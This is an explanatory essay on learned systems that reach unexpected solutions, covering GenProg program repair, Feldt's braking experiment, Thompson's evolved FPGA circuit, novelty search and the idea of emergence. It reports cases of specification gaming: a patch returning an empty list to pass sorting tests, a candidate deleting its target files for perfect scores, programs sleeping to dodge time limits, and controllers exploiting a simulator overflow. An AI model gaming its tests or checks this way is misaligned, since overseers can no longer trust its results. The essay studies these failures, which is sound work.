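# Surprising solutions from learned systems: simple tasks solved in unexpectedly complex ways, and whether that is creativity

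## How a program comes to a solution its author did not write

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from search or training rather than from steps that a person wrote. In most software, such as a payroll program, a programmer decides how to compute each deduction or other result. To build a learned system, a programmer supplies a way of scoring results and a procedure for improving the score, and the computer runs that procedure until it finds something that scores well. The outcome may be a walking gait, an electronic circuit, a strategy for a board game or a few lines of code, and the programmer often did not foresee it.

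*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes 32 cases of surprising solutions from experiments with simulated evolution, and *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds 26 from machine learning more widely. Some of these solutions score well but miss the purpose of the task. Others achieve the purpose in a way nobody had considered, and a few solve a simple task with a far more complex method than it seems to need.

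The objective is the score that the search or training is meant to increase. Researchers call it a fitness function in simulated evolution and a reward in trial-and-error learning. Nearly all the cases in this literature involve one of three procedures for increasing an objective.

### Evolution, trial and error, and small adjustments

An evolutionary algorithm loosely imitates biological evolution. It starts with a population of candidate solutions, usually random. Lehman and colleagues give the example of a controller for a legged robot, where a natural fitness function is the distance the robot walks before it falls. The algorithm tests every controller, selects those that went farthest, and copies them with small random changes (mutation). Many versions also combine parts of two good candidates (crossover). The copies form the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Most random changes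 make a controller worse, and selection removes them. The few that add distance survive, and later changes build on them. Nothing in the program describes how to walk. The engineers specify the fitness function and the rules for copying, and the gait develops through the accumulated changes.

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. The learner, called an agent, receives information about its situation, takes an action and gets back a number, the reward. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses actions. Dharna and colleagues describe a household robot that earns positive reward for bringing a mug closer to the sink and negative reward for breaking it. Early in training the policy is close to random. The training procedure then makes actions that tend to precede high total rewards more probable, and those that tend to precede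 low totals less probable. Because the total counts, a good policy may accept a small loss now for a larger gain later. Delayed rewards also make learning difficult. In chess, the programmer can set a reward of +1 for a win and nothing before the end, without specifying anything about openings. The procedure must then work out, over a great many games, which moves contributed to the wins.

In most current systems the policy is itself a neural network, and so is the part of a chatbot that produces text. A neural network is a large formula built from simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers, the weights, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to the next layer. Training typically starts from random weights. The procedure feeds in an example, measures how far the output is from the desired output, and calculates for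 every weight whether a slightly higher or a slightly lower value would have reduced the error. It then moves each weight a little in the helpful direction and takes the next example. (Reducing an error and increasing an objective come to the same thing: the objective is the error with its sign reversed.)

The arithmetic can be seen in a network with a single weight *w*, whose output is *w* times its input. Suppose the only training example pairs the input 2 with the desired output 6. If *w* starts at 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the squared error with respect to *w* is 2 × (2*w* − 6) × 2, which is −16 at *w* = 1, so raising *w* lowers the error. With a step size of 0.05, *w* rises by 0.8 to 1.8. The slope there is −9.6, so the next step takes *w* to 2.28, and further steps bring it arbitrarily close to 3, a value nobody typed in. Reading off what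 training has arrived at is easy with one weight, but it is a research problem in a large model, where billions of weights are adjusted together.

Developers also combine these procedures. According to Dharna and colleagues, they train today's large general-purpose models first on vast amounts of internet data, then by reinforcement learning for skills such as mathematics and coding. In every case, a person writes the objective and the search procedure, and the procedure finds the solution.

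### GenProg and the empty list

GenProg, a tool that Westley Weimer and others introduced in 2009, is an evolutionary algorithm for repairing faulty programs. It illustrates the division of labour clearly because its objective is simply to pass the tests. As Le Goues, Forrest and Weimer (2013) explain in *Current challenges in automatic software repair*, the user supplies the faulty program and a set of tests. At least one test must fail at the outset, and it represents the bug. The other tests already pass, and they represent behaviour that the repair must keep.

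Each candidate in the population is a patch, a list of edits to the original program. GenProg starts from random patches, applies each one and runs the tests. A patch's fitness is a weighted sum of the tests it passes, with the initially failing tests usually counting for more. A patch that stops the program from compiling scores zero. GenProg selects high-scoring patches as parents, swaps parts of their edit lists, and then mutates them by deleting, inserting or replacing a statement. It copies every statement it adds from elsewhere in the same program. The run ends when a patch passes every test or time runs out.

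Schulte, Forrest and Weimer (2010), in *Automated Program Repair through the Evolution of Assembly Code*, used the same approach on low-level machine instructions at a small scale, with 40 candidates, at most ten generations, and typically five passing tests and one failing one. They tried it on a short routine for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, which ran forever when the first number was zero and the second was not. They wrote the routine in three programming languages and obtained two distinct repairs for the C version, one for Java and ten for Haskell, all of which passed the tests.

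The best-known GenProg result came from an MIT Lincoln Laboratory evaluation on a sorting program that sometimes failed to sort. *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) summarises the tests as checking that the output was in sorted order. GenProg's repair made the program always return an empty list.

The test for order compares each number with the next and fails the program if the larger comes first. A list of five numbers has four pairs to compare. An empty list has none, so it passes. The table below applies the test to three invented inputs, the second of which exposes the bug.

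| Input | Faulty program | Correct repair | Empty-list program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3: pass | 1, 2, 3: pass | empty: pass |
| 5, 4, 4 | 4, 5, 4: fail | 4, 4, 5: pass | empty: pass |
| 9, 7, 8, 6 | 6, 7, 8, 9: pass | 6, 7, 8, 9: pass | empty: pass |
| Tests passed, order only | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Tests passed, order and same numbers | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The empty-list program and a correct repair both get full marks on the original tests. GenProg stops at the first patch with full marks, so the outcome depends on which of the two the search reaches first. A rough calculation suggests that this is more likely to be the empty-list program. Suppose the program has 50 statements, GenProg is equally likely to choose any type of edit and any statement, and deleting one particular statement is enough to stop the output. A random mutation then makes that deletion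 about once in 150 tries (one in three for the type of edit, one in 50 for the place). If the correct repair is to insert one particular statement in one particular place, a random mutation makes it about once in 7,500 tries, because GenProg must also choose the right statement of the 50 to copy.

A repair that takes two edits is even harder to find, because one edit alone may not improve the program. Le Goues and colleagues give the example of a bug that needs a lock before some shared data and an unlock after it. A patch with only the lock will almost certainly do worse than no patch, so selection tends to discard it before the unlock can be added.

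Checking that the output contained the same numbers as the input, each the same number of times, would have excluded the empty list, as the last row of the table shows. Checking only the output's length would also have excluded it, but a program that printed the first number over and over would still have passed. Correct order and unchanged contents together define sorting completely. Weimer confirms that more tests did produce a better repair, and he reports the same for a web server called nullhttpd. GenProg was given five tests of the server's ordinary behaviour and had to fix a security hole in the code that handles POST requests, which browsers use to send data to a site. It closed the hole by removing POST handling altogether. With a sixth test added, GenProg produced a high-quality repair.

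Researchers disagree about how often this happened. Le Goues and colleagues inspected the patches for sixteen bugs by hand and thought them acceptable, but they also observed that GenProg tended to lose functionality where the tests were inadequate. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-And-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the reported patches of GenProg and two similar systems. They found that the vast majority of the accepted patches were incorrect and that each amounted to a single change that deleted functionality. If they are right, the empty list was an unusually clear example of what GenProg ordinarily produced.

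In another GenProg experiment, the researchers stored the ideal output in text files and gave a program higher fitness the closer its output came to it. Lehman and colleagues report that after several generations, many candidates suddenly had perfect scores although they were still plainly broken. One candidate had deleted the target files when it ran. With the files gone, the test function gave perfect scores to that candidate and to all of its peers, most of which had presumably done nothing unusual.

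In a third case, the researchers capped the processor time a program could use, because random edits often produce infinite loops. GenProg then produced programs that slept forever. A sleeping program uses no processor time, so it never reaches the cap. Lehman and colleagues report that in all of these cases the researchers changed the fitness function or prohibited the behaviour, and that GenProg eventually produced improved programs.

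### What the designer wants, what the objective measures, what the search finds

In the sorting case, the designer wanted a program that sorts, but the objective measured only whether neighbouring numbers in the output were in order. The search found a program that returns nothing, which met the objective because an empty output has no numbers out of order.

The tests did not fully measure what was wanted because they left out a requirement too obvious to write down, that a sorting program should give the numbers back. A human programmer would know this without being told, but GenProg was guided only by the test score. Better tests narrow this gap but in practice do not close it. Looking back on GenProg in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out that tests are inherently partial, so it is always possible to construct a program that passes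 them but fails the full, unwritten specification. For example, a program that had memorised the three answers in the table above would pass all three tests, even with the extra check. The same problem applies to newer machine-learning tools, because researchers also use tests to judge the repairs these tools propose.

A search can return an odd solution even when its objective is sound. The objective only ranks candidates, and many very different candidates can share the top rank. The one the search returns depends on where it starts, what changes it can make and when it stops, and none of these need resemble the way a person would look for an answer.

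GenProg also did this when it repaired the interpreter for the programming language PHP. The interpreter counts the references to each object and frees the object's memory when the count reaches zero. In one rare situation it lowered the count too far and freed memory that was still in use. The human developers added a check for that situation and, when it occurred, called a safer function instead of the harmful one. GenProg's patch kept the harmful call but added code after it, adapted from a neighbouring function, that recognised the situation, raised the count back up, and then called the same safer function. In a 2013 article, Le Goues and colleagues judged that the two patches had the same logical effect and were similar in length, but that the human one was perhaps more natural because it prevents the wrong count instead of correcting it afterwards.

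No one wrote the empty list, which is a failure, or the PHP patch, which is a success, and they raise three questions. The first is why GenProg's results would surprise the people who wrote every rule it follows. The second is why a search with a simple goal would settle on a roundabout way of reaching it, sometimes one so involved that specialists need months to work out what it does. The third is whether to call a result creative when it is new and works.

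## What surprise is and what a report of it proves

A result surprises a person when it differs markedly from what that person expected, whether the expectation came from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. Lehman and colleagues use this definition and point out that it makes surprise part of the experimenter's subjective experience. GenProg's patch, which returned an empty list, surprised people who expected it to repair a sorting program, but it would not have surprised a colleague who had already noticed that an empty list passes any test of order. A report of surprise is therefore hard to assess without knowing what the observer expected.

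### Why the author of a program may not foresee its result

Surprise is easy to confuse with novelty, which means being different from what existed before. A well-shuffled pack of cards is almost certainly in a new order, but that surprises nobody. A result can also be surprising without being new. Lehman and colleagues describe a simulated soft-bodied creature that evolved to crawl much like an inchworm, which is a very old way of moving.

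Surprise is also different from unpredictability. Nobody can predict the toss of a fair coin, but neither heads nor tails is surprising. The empty list was predictable, since anyone who had run the sorting tests on an empty output would have seen the problem in a minute, but apparently nobody thought of it.

In other cases, thinking harder would not have helped. Lehman and colleagues write that for many programs, nobody can predict the outcome without running the program, even though an algorithm is a list of unambiguous instructions. The best-known result of this kind is Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no general method can determine, for every program and every input, whether the program will ever stop.

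Turing's proof allows shortcuts in particular cases. A program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes a thousand steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,500 at once. The proof also doesn't rule out predicting a search that stops after a fixed number of generations, since running the search shows what it produces. The practical obstacle is the amount of calculation. In *Generating diverse software versions with genetic programming*, Feldt (1998) evolved programs that control the braking of aircraft. Each run had 1,000 programs per generation, 200 generations and 25 test landings per program. Although Feldt wrote the rules of the search, he could not have worked through the resulting five million simulated landings in his head.

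### The emergence test

Even a system with two rules can behave unpredictably. Langton's ant is a simulated ant that moves one cell at a time on a grid of white cells. If it lands on a white cell, it paints the cell black and turns right. If it lands on a black cell, it paints the cell white and turns left. The first four moves take it round a small square, and on the fifth it reaches a cell it has already painted and turns the other way. After thousands of disorderly moves, the ant starts to build a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends indefinitely in one direction.

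The highway is a standard example of emergence, behaviour of a whole that is not evident from the rules governing its parts. In artificial life, the field that builds simulated or robotic systems with lifelike behaviour, researchers applied the word so freely that Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life* (1999), proposed a test for it. Their model was Turing's test for machine intelligence, which sidesteps the definition of intelligence and relies on whether a human judge can tell a machine from a person in conversation. The emergence test likewise relies on an observer, and it has three conditions:

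1. **Design.** A designer builds the system by describing local interactions between its components in one language, L1.
2. **Observation.** An observer who fully knows the design describes the behaviour of the running system in a language L2.
3. **Surprise.** L1 and L2 are different, and the causal link between the programmed interactions and the observed behaviour is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

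For the ant, L1 covers single moves and the colours of cells, while L2 covers patterns that spread over thousands of cells. Ronald and colleagues know the rules but are still surprised by the highway, so they count it as emergent. They also count the building done by a colony of simulated wasps as emergent. Each wasp places a brick according to a table that lists what to do for each arrangement of nearby bricks, and the colony builds structures strikingly like natural nests.

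They do not count the behaviour of a wall-following robot as emergent. Its program contains one behaviour for avoiding obstacles and another for seeking walls, and anyone who knows about both can readily work out that the robot will travel alongside a wall. Luc Steels had called the same behaviour emergent. He defined a behaviour as emergent if describing it takes categories that are not needed to describe the components. Neither component here uses the idea of keeping an equal distance from the wall.

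A simulated flock of birds illustrates the disagreement. Each bird steers to avoid crowding its neighbours, to match their heading and to stay near them, and the flock parts smoothly around an obstacle and joins up again. Ronald and colleagues consider this a clear case of emergence when it was new in 1987, but suggest it may have stopped qualifying once the technique became common in computer graphics, even though the flock itself had not changed. Someone who wants emergence to be a property of the system will find this unacceptable and prefer a definition like Steels's. Lehman and colleagues also describe emergence without mentioning surprise, as something that results from lower-level parts but is best understood at a more abstract level. Their example is a copper atom at the tip of a statue's nose, because history and politics explain why it is there better than physics does.

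Another weakness of the third condition is that people are easily surprised. Ronald and Sipper (2001) give the example of an audience watching a novice magician, and conclude that surprise should be judged by how hard the observer must work to connect the rules with the behaviour. By that standard the empty list is a weak case, because reading the patch and the test together explains it. The highway is a stronger case, since an observer can know both rules and still not see why it forms. Ronald and colleagues also mention a stricter version of the test, in which experimenters write down their expectations before they run the system. That would make the surprise much easier for others to check.

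### Two measures of surprise

Surprise can be measured if an observer's expectations can be written as probabilities. The simplest measure is surprisal, which is −log₂ *p* bits for an event the observer gave probability *p*. An event with probability one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving of the probability adds another bit. When AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, played its celebrated Move 37 in 2016, it estimated the chance of a human choosing that move at roughly 1 in 10,000, which corresponds to a surprisal of about 13.3 bits.

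Surprisal measures only how improbable an event was, and improbable events are often uninformative. To someone who is sure that a coin is fair, thirteen heads in a row and any particular jumble of thirteen heads and tails are equally improbable, at 13 bits each. But most people are not quite sure, and the run of heads would make them suspect the coin, whereas the jumble would not. Bayesian surprise measures this change of mind. It compares the observer's beliefs before the event (the prior) with the beliefs after it (the posterior):

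Bayesian surprise = the sum, over all hypotheses, of posterior × log₂(posterior ÷ prior).

If the event leaves every belief where it was, each ratio is 1, each logarithm is 0, and the surprise is zero.

Robert Feldt's 1997 experiment is a good case for this measure. In the task, which Feldt's 1998 paper describes in detail, an incoming aircraft hooks on to a cable, and a computer brakes it by applying pressure to two drums attached to the cable. The evolved program updates the pressure every 10 metres, based on how much cable has run out and how fast the drum is turning. It must stop aircraft of 4 to 25 tonnes within 335 metres, without subjecting the pilot to more than 2.8 times the force of gravity or overloading the cable, the hook or the airframe. Feldt (1999) explains in *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases* that a simulator calculates each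 landing and the program receives penalties for every requirement it misses, so a perfect program scores zero.

According to Lehman and colleagues, Feldt expected the search to need many generations. Instead it produced nearly perfect programs almost immediately, even for heavy bombers. Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that he had been 90 per cent sure that the simulator was sound and had given a 10 per cent chance to its being flawed. Suppose also that a near-perfect early score had a probability of 0.01 with a sound simulator and 0.5 with a flawed one. The overall probability of such a score was then

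0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.059.

The flawed simulator accounts for 0.05 of this 0.059, so the belief in a flaw should rise from 0.1 to 0.05 ÷ 0.059, or about 0.85. The belief that the simulator is sound falls from 0.9 to about 0.15. The Bayesian surprise is

0.85 × log₂(0.85 ÷ 0.1) + 0.15 × log₂(0.15 ÷ 0.9) ≈ 2.6 − 0.4 = 2.2 bits.

A colleague who had seen many simulators fail might have started with even odds. The table compares the two, again with invented numbers.

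| | Trusting observer | Wary observer |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in a flaw before the score | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Probability given to a near-perfect early score | 0.059 | 0.255 |
| Surprisal of the score | 4.1 bits | 2.0 bits |
| Belief in a flaw after the score | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Bayesian surprise | 2.2 bits | 0.9 bits |

The wary observer ends up more certain of the flaw but is less surprised by the score, because the score changed their beliefs less.

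Feldt could find no fault in the evolutionary algorithm, so he suspected the simulator and found the flaw there. A computer stores each number in a limited space, and one that is too large can roll over to zero, like a car's mileage counter after all nines. Some evolved programs braked so violently that the calculated force on the hook overflowed. The simulator then recorded a force of zero, meaning no strain on the aircraft, the cable or the pilot, and gave a perfect score to a program that would have wrecked the plane.

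Feldt seems to have been right to distrust an easy success, judging by the figures he published in 1998. He evolved 80 programs, five for each of 16 settings of the search, and tested each on 10,000 simulated landings. The best program failed 392 landings and the worst failed 3,609. On 22 of the landings, 79 of the 80 programs failed. In *Biomimetic Software Engineering Techniques for Dependability* (2002), Feldt concluded that the task was too hard for the evolutionary algorithm.

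He also used the capacity to surprise in software testing. His 2002 thesis describes a programmer's workbench that searches for tests that reveal unfamiliar features of a piece of software, so that developers can compare these features with what they expected. In a case study, it found faults in both the software and its specification. Lehman and colleagues report that the overflow experiment led to theories about using evolution this way, and that researchers later recognised the resulting papers as important early work in search-based software engineering.

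### Searching for novelty and for surprise

A search can also use novelty or surprise as its objective. Novelty search grew out of an accident on Picbreeder, a website where users breed pictures by choosing which ones to vary and recombine. Kenneth Stanley, one of its creators, was breeding variations on an alien face when he noticed that the eyes had moved down and looked like car wheels. He soon had a good picture of a car. This gave him the idea for an algorithm that ignores the goal and selects whatever differs most from what it has already produced, and he developed it with Joel Lehman.

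In *Surprise Search* (2016), Gravina, Liapis and Yannakakis rewarded behaviour for differing from a prediction instead of from past behaviour. They tested surprise search and novelty search on simulated robots navigating a maze, and described each robot's behaviour by where it ended up. Novelty search scores a robot by its average distance from the 15 nearest end points, drawn from the current generation and an archive of earlier novel ones. Surprise search groups the end points of the last two generations into clusters, calculates how each cluster's centre has moved, and predicts that it will move the same way again. It then scores a robot by its distance from the nearest predicted centre.

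Suppose there is a single cluster, and its centre was at (10, 20) two generations ago and at (14, 22) in the last one. The prediction is (18, 24). A robot that stops exactly there has a surprise score of zero, even if no robot has been there before. A robot that goes back to (10, 20) scores about 8.9, even though earlier robots have already reached that area. Novelty search would score the first robot higher.

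Gravina and colleagues compared the two methods with an ordinary search that rewards ending close to the goal. They ran each method 50 times on a medium and a hard maze, with a limit of 75,000 robot trials per run.

| | Surprise search | Novelty search | Closeness to goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, runs solved | 50 | 49 | 35 |
| Medium maze, average trials | 14,897 | 18,993 | 48,266 |
| Hard maze, runs solved | 49 | 48 | few |
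| Hard maze, average trials | 21,390 | 27,167 | 72,427 |

Rewarding closeness works badly in the hard maze because a dead end lies near the goal. Robots that enter it score well, and to do better they would first have to move away from the goal and lose points. The other two methods avoid this trap because neither uses the goal.

Surprise search's advantage over novelty search is less certain. The number of trials varied widely between runs, and Gravina and colleagues claim a statistically significant gain in speed only over the search for closeness. They also tuned the number of clusters separately for each maze, trying many values and keeping the one with the most successful runs, and they used the same mazes for the comparison. But the prediction clearly mattered, because the method did little better than random search when they replaced the predicted points with random ones. Surprise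 search also produced larger neural networks for controlling the robots, with about 45 connections on average against 30 for novelty search.

This algorithm uses a straight-line forecast from two generations of data in place of an observer. A robot can score highly by departing from that forecast without doing anything a researcher would find odd, and one that solves the maze does what the researchers hoped for.

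### What the collected anecdotes can establish

Most of the evidence that learned systems surprise their makers comes from people's accounts of their own work. Lehman and colleagues collected such accounts by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. They received 90 submissions and chose 32 for what they call a "greatest hits" collection, and the contributors of the chosen anecdotes became co-authors of the paper. The 2020 journal version describes the same procedure. Lehman and colleagues call the accounts first-hand and fact-checked.

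Dharna and colleagues, whose collection appeared in August 2026, set out to do the same for machine learning as a whole. Of their 26 anecdotes, 16 are new accounts by the scientists involved. They took the other ten from researchers' interviews, publications and other public statements, and sometimes wrote to the researchers to clarify details. They mark direct quotations and list the source of each anecdote. They wanted behaviour that turned up while people were studying something else, so with one exception they left out staged tests, in which researchers set up a situation to see whether a model will deceive or threaten someone.

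First-hand accounts are the natural evidence for surprise, since only the experimenter can report what he or she expected. They are less dependable for details recalled long afterwards. Lehman and colleagues place Feldt's braking system on an aircraft carrier, while Feldt's papers of 1998 and 1999, which evidently concern the same system, place it on a runway. The error does not affect the point of the story, but it shows that fact-checking can miss mistakes in such accounts. It is easier to confirm what a program did than what its author expected, because other people can inspect code, scores and videos. Sometimes the author's actions are also evidence of surprise. Feldt looked for a bug in his algorithm, which he would hardly have done if he had thought the scores were normal.

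Readers have a distortion of their own, hindsight bias, which is the tendency to overestimate how predictable an outcome was after learning it. The empty list, for example, seems obvious once the sorting test has been explained. Lehman and colleagues therefore ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway. The request is fair, but the same bias makes readers poor judges of how surprising a result was at the time. A prediction written down before the experiment, as in the stricter emergence test, would help with both problems, but few anecdotes include one.

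Selection limits the collections more severely. People with a good story are more likely to answer a call for stories, and the editors then pick the best. Neither collection counts the experiments that went as expected, so we can't use them to work out how often surprises happen. Selection may also hide surprises because, as Lehman and colleagues point out, researchers usually fix the bug, change the experiment and never publish the surprise. The true rate could be higher or lower than the anecdotes suggest.

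The 26 chosen cases show that unexpected behaviour occurs in many branches of AI. They do not demonstrate that it is "commonplace in modern AI", as Dharna and colleagues claim, though it may well be. Measuring how common it is requires a complete set of results to count, such as the reported GenProg patches that Qi and colleagues re-examined. But one well-documented case is enough to refute the idea that a program can produce only what its author had in mind, and both collections contain many.

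An anecdote without a traceable source does not prove that the event happened. In a story that teachers of machine learning have repeated for decades, an army trains a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The network does perfectly on the test photographs and then fails in the field. The photographs with tanks were all taken on cloudy days and the ones without on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather. Tellers disagree about which pictures were sunny, whether the task was to find tanks or to tell American tanks from Russian ones, and when it happened. No one has established an original source for the experiment in the form people tell it, and the number of retellings adds nothing to the evidence, since they may all go back to one invention or one garbled memory.

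The mistake in the story is possible, and Lehman and colleagues document a similar one. Kai Olav Ellefsen, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune evolved neural networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Some of the best networks ignored nearly all the information they received about the objects. The experimenters had always alternated food and poison, so a network could succeed by eating every other object. When they randomised the order, this strategy stopped working.

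## Evolved circuits and antennas that engineers would not have drawn

A search that tests its candidates on real equipment can use anything that physically affects the result, while one that tests them in a simulator can use only what the simulator contains, including mistakes like those Feldt's braking programs used. Engineers simplify the physics so that they can reason about a design, but a search doesn't have to. In the mid-1990s Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, removed these simplifications to see what kind of circuit would evolve.

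### Thompson's tone discriminator

Thompson (1997), in *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, used a field-programmable gate array (FPGA), a chip whose circuit a user can change by loading bits into its memory. His chip, a pre-release Xilinx XC6216, had 4,096 cells in a square grid. Each cell computes a simple logical function, such as giving 1 only when both its inputs are 1, and exchanges signals with its four neighbours. Thompson let the evolutionary algorithm configure a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Specifying what these cells did and how they were connected took 1,800 bits, which gave about 10⁵⁴² possible configurations. None of them could damage the chip, so the algorithm could try any of them.

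The circuit had to distinguish two tones, square waves of 1 kHz and 10 kHz, by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. With a clock this is easy, because the circuit can count ticks. If the clock ticks a million times a second, one cycle of the lower tone lasts 1,000 ticks and one cycle of the higher tone lasts 100. Thompson provided no clock and no external timing components, and many people thought the task impossible. Each cell reacts within about 5 nanoseconds (billionths of a second), while a cycle of even the faster tone lasts a tenth of a millisecond. Delaying a signal that long by passing it from cell to cell would take at least 20,000 cells, and the search had only 100.

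The algorithm began with 50 random strings of bits. It loaded each one on to the chip and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, while a device called an integrator added up the output voltage over each burst. Apart from a constant factor, the fitness was

| *k*₁ × (sum of the five 1 kHz readings) − *k*₂ × (sum of the five 10 kHz readings) |

The vertical bars mean that only the size of the difference counts, so either tone could produce the high voltage. The constants *k*₁ and *k*₂ differ by less than one per cent, but the search failed without them. Small measurement effects gave a slightly positive score to useless circuits that only copied their input to their output, and the search got stuck on them. Thompson chose the constants so that these circuits scored zero.

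Scoring circuits on their average output voltage also mattered. A circuit that averaged 2.6 volts for one tone and 2.5 for the other earned a little credit, and later changes could build on that small difference. In earlier experiments, which failed, Thompson had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between logic 0 and 1.

For each new generation, the algorithm kept the best string unchanged and bred the other 49 from parents chosen by rank, with an average of 2.7 mutations per string. Thompson followed the best circuit's output on an oscilloscope.

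| Generation | Output for 1 kHz | Output for 10 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | constant 5 V | constant 5 V |
| 220 | roughly a copy of the input | roughly a copy of the input |
| 650 | high, with occasional drops | roughly a copy of the input |
| 1,400 | mostly high, strange waveform | mostly low, strange waveform |
| 2,800 | low | high, with rapid glitches |
| 3,500 | low | high, apart from rare spikes |
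| 4,100 | low | high |

The run continued for about another thousand generations without visible improvement. The whole run took two to three weeks, mostly because each test lasted five seconds. Thompson worked on something else in the meantime.

Thompson wrote that the intermediate waveforms "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". A cell on the chip is a small group of transistors that amplifies its input so strongly that the output normally goes to its highest or lowest voltage, which engineers treat as 1 and 0. They usually let signals loop back only on the ticks of a clock, so that each cell has time to settle. Thompson didn't impose this rule, and the final circuit is full of loops that run without a clock.

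### What the analysis explained

To find out which cells mattered, Thompson had a program pick cells at random and fix their outputs at a constant 0 or 1, undoing the change if the score fell. The program could fix 68 of the 100 cells at the same time without lowering the score. Some of the remaining 32 had no path of wires to the circuit's output. Fixing one of these in the top-left corner caused only stray pulses or a short delay, but fixing one at the bottom right badly degraded the circuit, even though its output was not connected to anything. Thompson suggested that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or by electromagnetic coupling.

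He later returned to the circuit with his colleague Paul Layzell. They drew it as an ordinary logic diagram and found three parts, all with feedback loops. When the input goes high, the loops in the first two parts stop within 20 nanoseconds and every gate there settles at a fixed value. The third part, which produces the output, also stops changing. The output changes only when the input falls again, and it reaches the right value within 200 nanoseconds. That value depends on how long the input stayed high, which is 500 microseconds for the lower tone and 50 for the higher, yet the circuit appeared to be inactive throughout that time.

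Thompson and his colleague found this hard to believe and checked it in several ways. The chip's power consumption dropped to its resting level while the input was high. They routed internal signals to a pin one at a time, and built a detector on the chip for pulses too short to see from outside, but found no activity. Neither a computer simulation nor a copy made from separate small chips ever reproduced the circuit's behaviour.

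They made more progress by looking at the circuit's ancestors. The first ancestor to respond to frequency oscillated after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. In the final circuit, the first part oscillates in a similar way after each pulse, and the other two parts use the difference in the first 100 nanoseconds of this oscillation to produce a steady output. The unconnected cells all lie on or next to the signal paths between the parts. They evidently affect the delays on those paths, because changing the delays in a simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

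The feature that looked most mysterious had a reasonable explanation, but the two researchers still did not know how the chip retained the length of the pulse while nothing was switching. They ruled out circulating pulses, self-heating and other causes. They guessed that some stray capacitance slowly charged or discharged, but could not confirm it.

The circuit has only 32 working cells, but it is hard to understand because its operation depends on physical properties that a logic diagram leaves out. Thompson argued that this is a natural result of testing on real hardware. A person designing such a circuit on paper would have to calculate the electrical interactions of every piece of metal and silicon at once. Human designers avoid this by dividing a system into parts and restricting how the parts affect each other, which makes the design manageable but rules out most possible circuits.

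Without an explanation of the timing, an engineer cannot predict where the circuit will fail, but even a partial explanation helps. A test of a few seconds cannot rule out a circuit running correctly for a month and then changing its behaviour. The later analysis makes that very unlikely for this circuit, because the input returns all of its logic to the same fixed state in every cycle.

### Other temperatures and other chips

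The chip's temperature stayed within about 5 degrees of 31 °C while the circuit evolved, and the circuit worked perfectly over that range. At 31 °C it gave a steady 5 volts for any tone above 4.5 kHz and 0 volts for any below 1.6 kHz, which left a good margin around the two test tones. Thompson then heated the chip to 43 °C with a 60-watt light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows on a cool evening. Heat disturbed the output for the higher tone, and cold disturbed it for the lower one. Both effects make sense because the circuit's only time reference is the behaviour of its own components, which changes with temperature.

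Thompson also loaded the circuit onto a different corner of the same chip, where its fitness fell by about 7 per cent. Another member of the final population came within 0.1 per cent of perfect fitness there, and only a hundred more generations restored perfect performance. The original circuit also did worse on a second chip of the same model.

The experiment had few direct successors for a long time. *Resurrecting FPGA Intrinsic Analog Evolvable Hardware* (Whitley, Yoder and Carpenter, 2021) attributes this mainly to the loss of the chip. Xilinx discontinued the series, and manufacturers kept the bit formats of later chips secret, so researchers no longer knew which bit controlled what. Explanations given elsewhere include slow tests and the difficulty of evolving larger circuits. Engineers outside the field eventually worked out the bit format of a cheap modern chip, the Lattice iCE40.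 Whitley and colleagues used that chip to repeat an earlier experiment in which Thompson tried to evolve a circuit that pulses at a set frequency.

Whitley and colleagues evolved a circuit that reached the target count of pulses, though its frequency wandered by up to 100 Hz. They then loaded it on to three other chips of the same model. It produced nothing on two of them and ran at a completely different frequency, around 30 kHz, on the third. Heating the original chip to 62 °C raised the frequency by several orders of magnitude before the output dropped to zero, and the circuit behaved normally again when the chip cooled. A simple hand-made oscillator ran on all four chips they tried, at between 9.4 and 9.9 MHz. The chips differ by a few per cent even with a conventional circuit, and the evolved circuit depended far more heavily on such differences. The comparison is a little unfair, as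 the hand-made oscillator did not have to hit a particular frequency.

A second group repeated the tone experiment. *Evolving Hardware by Direct Bitstream Manipulation of a Modern FPGA* (2022) presents a tone discriminator evolved on an iCE40, using a set-up that could load over 130 times as many circuits per second as previous ones. Success on a different chip makes it less likely that Thompson's result depended on some peculiarity of the Xilinx chip.

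To evolve circuits that would work on many chips, Thompson proposed testing each candidate on about ten chips from separate batches, held at different temperatures and supply voltages, and scoring it on all of them. A circuit that relied on one chip's defects would then score badly. He later built a test environment of this kind, which he named the Evolvatron. Other researchers at Sussex later evolved robot-control circuits that worked in several areas of a chip made of configurable transistors.

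For spacecraft electronics, NASA explored letting the circuit change again when conditions change. NASA Tech Briefs (2004) describes hardware that can redesign and reconfigure its circuits during operation, for missions in which electronics must function below −220 °C or above 470 °C. In *Temperature Tolerant Evolvable Systems Utilizing FPGA Boards and Bias-Controlled Amplifiers*, a processor monitors the circuit and resets its switches when performance declines. The circuit's fragility is then less of a problem, as long as the processor itself keeps working in the heat.

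### An oscillator that was a radio

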